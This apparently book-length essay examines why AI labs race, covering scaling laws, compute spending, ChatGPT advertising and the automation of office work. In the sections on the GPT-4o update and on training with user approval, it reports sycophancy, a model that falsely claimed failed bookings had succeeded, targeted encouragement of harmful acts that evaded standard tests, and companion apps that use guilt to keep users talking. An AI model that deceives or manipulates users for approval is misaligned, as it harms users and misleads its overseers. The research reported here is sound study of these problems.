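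The capital account better explains what labs compete with and what they lose by waiting. Labs could try to be first in private research, as military laboratories often do, but Anthropic has to keep releasing models to customers who can leave. It also has to weigh safety work against uses of money with a more certain return. These pressures come from selling AI as a product, and a race model that gives every lab a fixed prize for winning leaves them out.

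The capital explanation is weaker as a claim about particular investors than as a claim about commerce in general. Evidence that releases bring in revenue supports the view that labs race partly for money, but it does not show that venture funds or cloud companies set the pace. A founder who owned a whole lab and had no debt would also lose revenue if a competitor released a better model.

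## Whether ever-larger models are a scientific need or a business strategy

A lab that falls behind its competitors can lose customers, and labs have tried to stay ahead largely by training bigger models, meaning models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training a bigger model on more text takes more computing power, which few companies can afford. Some critics therefore suspect that big technology companies favour scale because it keeps others out, while defenders of scale say that companies favour it because it works.

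### The case against bigger models

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the cost of large models concentrates power in the few companies that can afford them, which then have a reason to keep the field focused on size. The paper accepts that scale is sometimes useful, but disputes the claims that it drives most improvement and that every interesting problem needs a large model.

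In a comparison across six kinds of task, including outlining structures in medical images and understanding text, the performance gains from larger models or longer running times tended to level off. Performance also varied as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. For the tables of data that businesses typically keep, older methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. In a study of seizures in people with epilepsy, deep learning predicted outcomes no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

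Costs rise quickly as models grow. Varoquaux and colleagues calculate that the size of large models was doubling every five months, while the price of computer memory had hardly changed in a decade. Larger models also cost more each time someone uses them. The travel company Booking.com found that beyond a certain point, making its models more accurate no longer earned it more money.

Three large cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, and start-ups paid up to 80–90% of their early funding to cloud providers. Academic reviewers ask for large experiments that most universities can't afford, which makes researchers depend on industry. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes a similar feedback loop, in which benchmarks, financial incentives and exaggerated claims keep research focused on scale.

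This is good evidence about who benefits from scale, but that alone does not establish why the labs chose it. Most of the examples are narrow tasks. A hospital that only needs to outline tumours can use a small model, but frontier labs want to sell one model that writes software, answers legal questions and much else. Businesses also still use small methods. In industry surveys that the critics themselves cite, simple linear and tree-based models were the most widely used. The critics' evidence is therefore stronger against the belief that all AI needs scale than against the labs' belief that general-purpose AI needs it.

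### What scaling laws measure

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls smoothly as compute rises. The authors included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, both now at Anthropic. If a lab divides its compute well between the size of the model and the length of training, and has enough data, the loss L is

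L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase lowers it by another 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million times.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. At the same price for compute, the next 11% improvement would require a run costing $1 billion, and the one after that $10 billion. *Green AI* (2019) had already observed that spending more on models still improved them, but at a falling rate. The formula made that rate predictable. A lab could now tell an investor roughly how much technical improvement a given sum would buy, which is unusual in research.

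The 11% reduction in loss does not translate directly into usefulness. Lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.67 raises the probability a model gives the correct token from about 5% to about 7%. No model can reach a loss of zero, because people don't write predictably. Kaplan and colleagues suggested, very tentatively, that the lowest possible loss might be around 1.7. If so, the same reduction closes about a quarter of the gap between 3.0 and that minimum.

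Small improvements can matter a lot in long tasks. An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time. Larch's model for checking hospital bills, by contrast, may already catch nearly every error a hospital cares about, so a better model would add little. The formula cannot distinguish these cases. Kaplan and his co-authors left open whether lower loss would make models better at real tasks, and warned that smooth progress in loss could hide sudden changes in ability.

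They also recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the budget, a lab should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their methods used the formula

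L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the lowest possible loss, and the other letters are constants that the authors estimated from their results. Making the model bigger shrinks only the middle term. The last term, which depends on the amount of text, stays the same.

To test this, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on a wide range of tests and cost less to run. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), re-examines the precision that Hoffmann and colleagues claimed for their estimates, but the comparison between the two models does not depend on that precision.

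Chinchilla supports the critics in one respect, since it showed that labs had been building models too large for their computing budgets. But researchers at Google, one of the largest owners of computing power, found and published the more efficient method. A company that wanted scale mainly to keep competitors out would have had reason to keep the method secret.

OpenAI's leaders decided to scale up their models before they took Microsoft's money, so it is also hard to blame investors for that decision. The 2020 paper later gave the leaders better evidence for it.

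### What each explanation predicts

If scale is mainly a business strategy, cheaper methods should match it, and companies with plenty of chips should neglect them. If scale is a technical need, developers who spend less should fall behind. To check either prediction, one has to separate four uses of compute that people often run together:

- In pre-training, a model learns to predict tokens from an enormous amount of text. The scaling laws above describe this stage.
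- In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.
- Researchers run experiments to find out which methods work.
- Answering users' requests, known as inference, takes compute every time.

A lab can cut the first and still spend more in total.

### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with less

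OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a large bet on pre-training, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, which Meta released in 2024, to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have improved on GPT-4. It improved at least that much, but was a commercial disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

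OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. Until September 2024, most labs used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a lab cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. A model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need about $20 million and $2 million.

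This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better methods achieve the same performance with less compute. OpenAI had access to more computing power than almost anyone, yet it quickly adopted the more efficient method. This case contradicts the prediction that companies with abundant chips will neglect such methods.

Competition seems to have made the model smaller. OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long while rivals such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. This is an outside reconstruction, since OpenAI has not published the figures. If it is right, a race for customers can lead a lab to build whichever good model it can finish first rather than the largest one possible.

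The savings did not reduce OpenAI's overall spending. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs or customers. Developing better methods therefore depends partly on having enough compute. A university might have the same ideas as OpenAI but be unable to test them on large models.

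Jevons paradox occurs when greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total. Varoquaux and colleagues give an example from 2012, when graduate students used a few graphics chips to beat an image-recognition system that ran on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. This could have made AI research cheap, but researchers bought more graphics chips instead. The producers Marx described likewise used a faster method to increase output.

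Epoch AI expected the retreat from larger training runs to be temporary. Post-training at first used such a small share of training compute that labs could scale it up many times without adding much to the total, but Epoch AI expected it to soon be so large that tripling it would nearly triple the total. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good data could prevent this.

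### DeepSeek and the four-month lag

The Chinese lab DeepSeek releases open-weight models, meaning that it publishes their parameters so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Closed models are available only through their owners. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score and estimates how much compute went into training some of the models. The table shows training compute as a multiple of GPT-4's.

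| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.3 | 148 |

A lab's training compute is a poor guide to how good its model will be when other labs use different methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute, and it came within a point of xAI's Grok 4 with about 1/120 of the compute. The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, but such errors could not plausibly account for a 120-fold difference.

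American export restrictions limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) suggests that this forced DeepSeek to do more with less powerful chips. If so, labs with easier access to chips may have put less effort into using them efficiently. This is a milder version of the critics' complaint, and it is more believable than the claim that those labs deliberately neglected efficiency.

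But DeepSeek's thrift did not give it the lead. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released ten days after DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 154. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

The true lag may be longer. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on photographs of furniture assembly. In June 2026, yaroslavvb's blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on a different index, matching a closed model from only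 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60.

Following is also easier than leading, because a follower knows which approach is worth trying. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked when it released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's first strong reasoning model came four months later, as *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts. A follower may also train on text written by a larger model, in which case the compute behind its own model is only part of the total required. DeepSeek's results are therefore better evidence that a lab can catch up cheaply than that it could have got there first for the same money.

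Frontier models have continued to improve. On Epoch AI's index, the best OpenAI model rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026. This counts against the claim that spending on compute no longer improves models. It is weaker evidence for ever-larger training runs, because Epoch AI gives no compute estimates for the newest closed models. Also, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, tripling the compute lowers the loss by only about 5%, so much of the progress in those years must have come from better data and methods, and from the experiments that produced them.

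### A method that suits those who can pay for it

A more moderate position is that scaling works and is also the approach rich companies are best placed to take. Anne Alexander, in *The AI arms race*, a Marxist account of the industry, accepts that compute and data on a vast scale produced most of the recent advances. She argues that this approach suited digital platforms such as Google, which already had data, data centres and money. The need for ever more equipment then concentrates the industry in fewer hands, as Marx expected competition to do. Her evidence includes the rise in electricity use by American data centres, from about 60 terawatt-hours in 2017 to 176 in 2023. This indicates how much companies are building, but it doesn't establish that the biggest builders will win.

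Five hyperscalers hold over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A technique that turns compute into better models suits these companies, whether or not they helped choose it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from the critique by Varoquaux and his co-authors that developers should neither treat scaling as the default nor always avoid it.

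Finance may also push labs towards scale. Lenders accept chips as security, as in Anthropic's deals with Broadcom, but they cannot repossess a better training method, which a competitor may also copy within months. If this influences how labs spend, a lab that relies on loans against its equipment should put a larger share of its money into hardware than a similar lab that relies on donations or shares. Comparing two such labs would be a useful test of the capital account, because the same scaling laws apply to both.

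The short lag also puts pressure on labs. Epoch AI points out that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a model that never improved, so it has to keep developing better ones or offer customers something else. This resembles Crotty's coerced investment, because a lab may spend heavily on its next model to protect the revenue it already has. A lab that cared only about being first would feel some of the same pressure, but it would not need to worry about customers switching to a cheaper model that was good enough.

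*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about what AI can do distract from the people who gain wealth and power by building it. The paper is right that concentrated ownership would matter even if every claim about scaling were true. But explaining why labs build large models requires asking whether large models work. If they do, a lab without investors would also want them, and ownership explains who can build them better than it explains why anyone would try.

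OpenAI and DeepSeek spend very different amounts, but both train large language models in broadly similar ways. Comparing them therefore shows only how much difference compute makes within that approach. Neither side currently has evidence of what researchers would have achieved if investors had put the same sums into a different one.

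## Products designed to hold users' attention

Every answer from a large model uses computing power, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI had to fund answers for the other users, more than a billion people, in some other way. It could persuade them to subscribe, use what they typed to improve its models, or show them advertisements.

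### What each source of revenue rewards

Suppose a chatbot company spends half a cent on each answer, and a user asks 300 questions a month. Serving that user costs $1.50. If one answer in four carries an advertisement that earns 3 cents, the user brings in $2.25, for a profit of 75 cents. Twice as many questions would double the profit. But if each advertisement earned only 1 cent, the company would lose 75 cents a month, and every extra question would add to the loss.

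Now suppose the user pays $8 a month and sees no advertisements. The company keeps $6.50 if the user asks 300 questions, but only $2 if the user asks 1,200. It wants subscribers to form a habit so that they keep paying, but it gains nothing from longer conversations. With advertising, the company profits from longer use, provided the advertisements earn more than the answers cost.

Conversations are also useful for training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that users rate a model's answers for free, which companies otherwise pay people to do.

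### Surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff gave the best-known account of businesses that profit from their users' data in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). A search engine keeps records of what people look for so that it can improve its results. After the dot-com crash, when investors were pressing Google for revenue, the company found that it could use leftover records to predict which advertisements people would click. Zuboff calls these records "behavioral surplus". Companies use them to predict behaviour and sell advertising targeted with those predictions. Since better predictions earn more, companies collect ever more intimate data, and eventually try to steer people's behaviour to make it more predictable.

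ChatGPT's advertising fits much of Zuboff's thesis. OpenAI chooses advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements, according to its *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026). A language model works out what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). OpenAI promises never to sell users' data, and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of clicks. That promise is consistent with Zuboff's account, in which Google also keeps users' data and sells predictions based on them.

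The thesis fits OpenAI's revenue less well. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising had a run rate of $1 billion at the end of August 2026. That is about $1 a year for each weekly user and roughly 2.5% of the company's revenue, compared with about 98% at Meta (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). OpenAI still earns most of its money from people and businesses who pay to use its models. It was also measuring how often people came back to ChatGPT years before it sold an advertisement.

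### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call flattery and needless agreement sycophancy. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

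Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that engineers made many versions of the update, kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a sample of users. The users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI also says it launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, despite testers' doubts.

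Managers chose a version partly by how often people returned, a measure closely tied to revenue, though neither account says that they set out to make money from flattery. OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023. Nick Turley, who had joined to help develop products that would make money and now runs ChatGPT, said the decision was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product.

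### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI first trains a chatbot to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, with reward signals that score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Suppose someone describes a bad business plan, and the model writes a frank answer and a flattering one. The scores below are invented.

| | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
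|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Once approval counts for more than about 43% of the total, training favours the flattering answer, even though nobody asked for flattery. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. The trial on users could not correct the mistake because it also measured what people liked.

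Training a model on user approval can lead to worse behavior than flattery. Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3, a small open-weight model, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

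In another task, simulated users asked for support in harmful behaviour, such as drug use or theft. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the trained model encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest score, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. In the booking task, filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false claims of success, but the model then found subtler ways to steer users away from booking.

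These experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the descriptions that marked some of them as gullible. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how common manipulation is in commercial chatbots.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to persuade readers with sales pitches for electronics, statements for political candidates and social media posts about the news. In each case, the model wrote two messages, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and training favoured the winner. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content.

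Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. The most striking figure in their abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The abstract also lists Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The gains in persuasion were modest, but they carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou checked, where readers preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

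Despite the paper's title, its experiment provides little evidence about rivalry. Both messages came from the same model during training, so a company with no competitors could use the same method to sell more.

### The heaviest users

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for about a month. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. A more humanlike voice made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, including more loneliness and less time with other people. In a companion study, the same institutions analysed over 4 million conversations from 4,076 people and surveyed those people about their feelings, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health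 crisis*.

The trial does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how long to chat beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Either way, a company that judges its chatbot by how much people use it will rate it as most successful with some of the users who are worst off.

### From daily users to advertising

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the goal "isn't to hold your attention", but adds that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. GPT-5, released that month, flattered users less.

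In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The announcement supports both explanations, since competition prompted it and the company responded with a target for user growth.

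OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. People on the free plan can opt out of the advertisements if they accept fewer messages. Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, as Olson (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*. By October, ChatGPT advertisements were available in 89 countries, and OpenAI was looking for "more native ways" for businesses to reach users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

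Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned on the day the test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In an essay reprinted by DT Next, she wrote that users had created an unprecedented "archive of human candor", partly because they believed the chatbot had no hidden agenda. She did not object to advertising as such and expected OpenAI to follow its rules at first, but she worried that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to break them later, as she thinks happened at Facebook. As alternatives, she suggested charging business customers more to pay for free users, or putting conversation data under independent control.

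OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the rule "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could follow this rule and still pursue a target for daily users, since someone who opens the app for a minute counts as one. No public evidence shows that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing the answers given to free users with those given to subscribers who see no advertisements. Both groups can switch to the same rival chatbots, so if OpenAI tuned only the free version for longer conversations, rivalry would be a poor explanation for the difference.

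### Similar rivals with different customers

Anthropic competes with OpenAI but earns most of its money from businesses. It has promised not to put advertisements in Claude, and mocked OpenAI's during the Super Bowl, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026). The capital accumulation explanation predicts this, because Anthropic has far fewer free users to pay for. A business that buys a coding assistant can also check whether the code works, which limits how much a company can earn by flattering its users.

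But Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, before it sold a chatbot, while OpenAI's launch process still had none when it released HH three years later. Revenue from businesses cannot explain that difference, which probably comes from the priorities of Anthropic's founders and researchers.

Companion apps sell the relationship itself. One such app, Replika, used OpenAI's technology at one time. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025, facing much stronger competition, OpenAI said it would allow erotic conversations for adults.

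Researchers have also measured what companion apps do to keep people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues had the app Chai choose replies that a model scored as likely to engage users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five of them answered more than a third of farewells, on average, with appeals to guilt, expressions of neediness or hints that the user would miss something. The sixth, designed for mental wellness, never did, so companion apps can be built without such replies.

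### Whether users simply want agreeable answers

Some people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said they felt they had lost a friend.

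A company that supplies what its customers enjoy is behaving like any other business. But people can enjoy each answer and still regret the overall effect, and thumbs-up ratings measure only the enjoyment. A non-profit that trained on the same ratings could produce the same flattery by accident, but it would have less reason than a company to keep the flattery once it noticed, or to set a target for daily users.

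Sycophancy also appears in models sold mainly to businesses. Anthropic found it in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The technology evidently produces some sycophancy whoever the main customers are, which weakens any claim that advertising or subscriptions are needed to produce it. The capital account is more convincing as an explanation of how a company responds once it notices the sycophancy.

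Companies sometimes correct the problem even when doing so could reduce daily use. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, and later released GPT-5 even though some users found it cold. But Altman said the version that replaced HH was also too sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. The company also had business reasons to act, since users were mocking ChatGPT and, by November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The corrections show that managers don't always maximise daily use, but they are weaker evidence that managers put users' welfare ahead of long-term profit.

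### Why a single "safety" variable misses this

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that lowers its safety level becomes more likely to finish first and more likely to cause a disaster. This trade-off does not describe HH, which had scored well on OpenAI's safety tests and whose release did not bring the company closer to more powerful AI. HH endangered particular users, and a lab could take every precaution against a global catastrophe while selling a chatbot that encourages delusions.

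A modeller could add a second variable for how strongly a product is designed to hold attention, and measure the lab's payoff in revenue. That payoff would depend on whether the lab earns money from subscriptions or advertisements, which the number of rivals cannot determine. A lab with no rivals would still choose to hold its users' attention if doing so were profitable. Competitors could make it try harder to hold attention, as they did at OpenAI in October 2025, or restrain it if users who disliked flattery could switch to a rival.

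## The drive to automate office and research work

Unlike advertisers, who pay for users' attention, employers who buy AI pay to get work done. Marxist writers use labour-process theory to explain why investors want to automate that work. The theory is about how employers organise work, who controls it, and who holds the skill and knowledge it needs.

### Planning the work and carrying it out

Marx argued in *Capital* that the effects of a machine depend on who owns it. A machine could shorten the working day by making tasks quicker. But an owner who has paid for it wants to keep it running, so the workers may end up working longer and harder. The International Socialist Organisation's *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle* applies this passage to AI. It cites a Harvard Business Review study that followed an American technology company of about 200 people for eight months. Employees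 who used generative AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked.

Marx also thought that owners used machines as weapons against strikes. But he did not expect owners to automate everything they could, because a machine has to cost less than the wages it replaces. He noted that women in England still sometimes hauled canal boats because they were cheaper than horses.

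Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, developed the theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A craftsman decides how to do a job and then does it. Managers who want more control separate planning from execution by studying the work, writing down the method and giving workers instructions. Braverman drew on the mathematician Charles Babbage to explain why this also saves money. Suppose a job takes eight hours, but only two of them need skill. A skilled worker at $60 an hour costs $480 for the whole job. If an unskilled worker at $20 an hour does the other six hours, the job costs $240. The skilled worker also loses bargaining power, because the employer now needs less of the skill and owns the written method.

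In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Matteo Pasquinelli traces AI back to the same division of labour. Babbage got the idea for his calculating machine from a French project to produce mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a large group of people only added and subtracted. Once people had made the work that simple, a machine could do it. Language models need less preparation of this kind, because they learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

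James Steinhoff interviewed workers and managers at AI companies for *Automation and Autonomy* (2021). He argues that even these highly skilled employees remain under their employers' control, and that companies are increasingly automating their work too. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and Steinhoff suggest that AI could become a general condition of production, like roads or electricity, which other businesses would need in order to operate.

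The theory predicts that employers will first automate work that is expensive, or whose workers have bargaining power, especially where managers have already broken it into steps. It also predicts that control will then pass from workers to employers, and partly to whoever owns the AI that employers rent. The International Socialist Organisation lists coding, indexing, translation, graphic design and editing as the first jobs under threat. It adds that the AI only has to be good enough for employers to use it to push down pay.

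The evidence that the labs control employers is weaker. In the 2026 newsletter *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, Alberto reports that Microsoft was cancelling its licences for Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost and switching to its own. Few other customers could build a replacement, but many could switch to another lab.

### The wage bill and the software budget

Brian Judge, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in a 2026 column, *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*, that investors would prefer a product that replaces workers to one that helps them. His reason is that software that helps employees write emails competes for part of a company's technology budget, while a system that does the whole job competes for its wage bill.

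Suppose a hospital employs ten billing clerks at $50,000 a year each and spends $20,000 a year on their software. A company selling the clerks a better program would compete for that $20,000. A system that replaced all ten clerks could cost $300,000 a year and still save the hospital $200,000.

Anthropic's prospectus largely supports Judge's argument. The company told investors that knowledge workers did work worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* cites a Grand View Research estimate of $302 billion for the cybersecurity market, another opportunity that the prospectus names. The $40 trillion figure is Anthropic's claim about how much room it has to grow, not a sales forecast.

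The prospectus describes making workers "meaningfully more productive", not replacing them, but a tool can do both. If it makes the ten clerks 25% faster, eight can do the same work. The hospital can then cut two jobs and save $100,000, or keep all ten clerks and check more bills. Whether the tool competes for money spent on wages depends partly on how the customer uses the time it saves.

Many customers seem to want the savings. Tax Research UK (2026) quotes Simon Johnson and Piero Novelli, who found that executives at large companies all expected AI to cut costs, but almost none could confidently name new sources of revenue. Blackhurst's *Companies are told to stop hiring humans* describes how the AI company Artisan advertised its product on billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans". According to Alberto, Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. That allows up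 to $18,000 a year per tool, which is far more than most office software costs but far less than a programmer's salary.

Some critics suspect that the labs talk about replacing workers mainly to raise money. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that AI companies are still hiring while their chief executives predict the end of software engineering. A writer for the LPE Project, which studies law and political economy, thinks politicians who warn of mass job losses have accepted the industry's story. Judge's argument is compatible with this criticism, because a lab can raise money on the promise of replacing workers whether or not the promise comes true. He adds that the warnings can be sincere and still serve the companies' financial interests.

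Judge's argument is a better explanation of why investors fund automation than of why labs race. A lab with no rivals would also want the hospital's $300,000, and would be more likely to get it. If three labs sold equally good systems, they would undercut each other and the hospital would keep most of the savings.

### Why employers might automate too much

The employers who buy AI may also be in a race. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that each decide how many jobs to automate. A firm that automates a job saves the difference between the worker's wage and the cost of the AI. But the displaced worker has less to spend, which reduces sales at every firm.

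Suppose there are five firms. Automating a job saves a firm 10, but the displaced worker spends 15 less, which costs each of the five firms 3. The firm that automates gains 7, its four rivals lose 12 between them, and the five together lose 5. If every firm automates one job, each saves 10 and loses 15, leaving it 5 worse off. But whatever the others do, a firm is better off by 7 if it automates, so all of them automate even if they foresee the loss.

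In general, a firm automates when the saving s is greater than its share of the lost demand, ℓ/N, where N is the number of firms. The lost demand is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that the worker recovers from a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products.

Competition makes the problem worse. With 15 firms instead of five, each would bear only 1 of the 15 in lost demand and gain 9 by automating. A monopolist would bear all 15 and would not automate the job. Better AI does not help. If AI produces more than the workers it replaces, each firm automates further to take customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when they all do so.

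Most of the usual remedies fail. A 30% tax on profits cuts the firm's gain from 7 to 4.9, so it still automates. A universal basic income supports sales but leaves the gain at 7. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the lost demand, but neither removes the problem unless it replaces all the lost spending. A tax of 12 on each automated job, equal to the harm done to the other firms, does work. It turns the firm's gain of 7 into a loss of 5, the same as the loss to the group.

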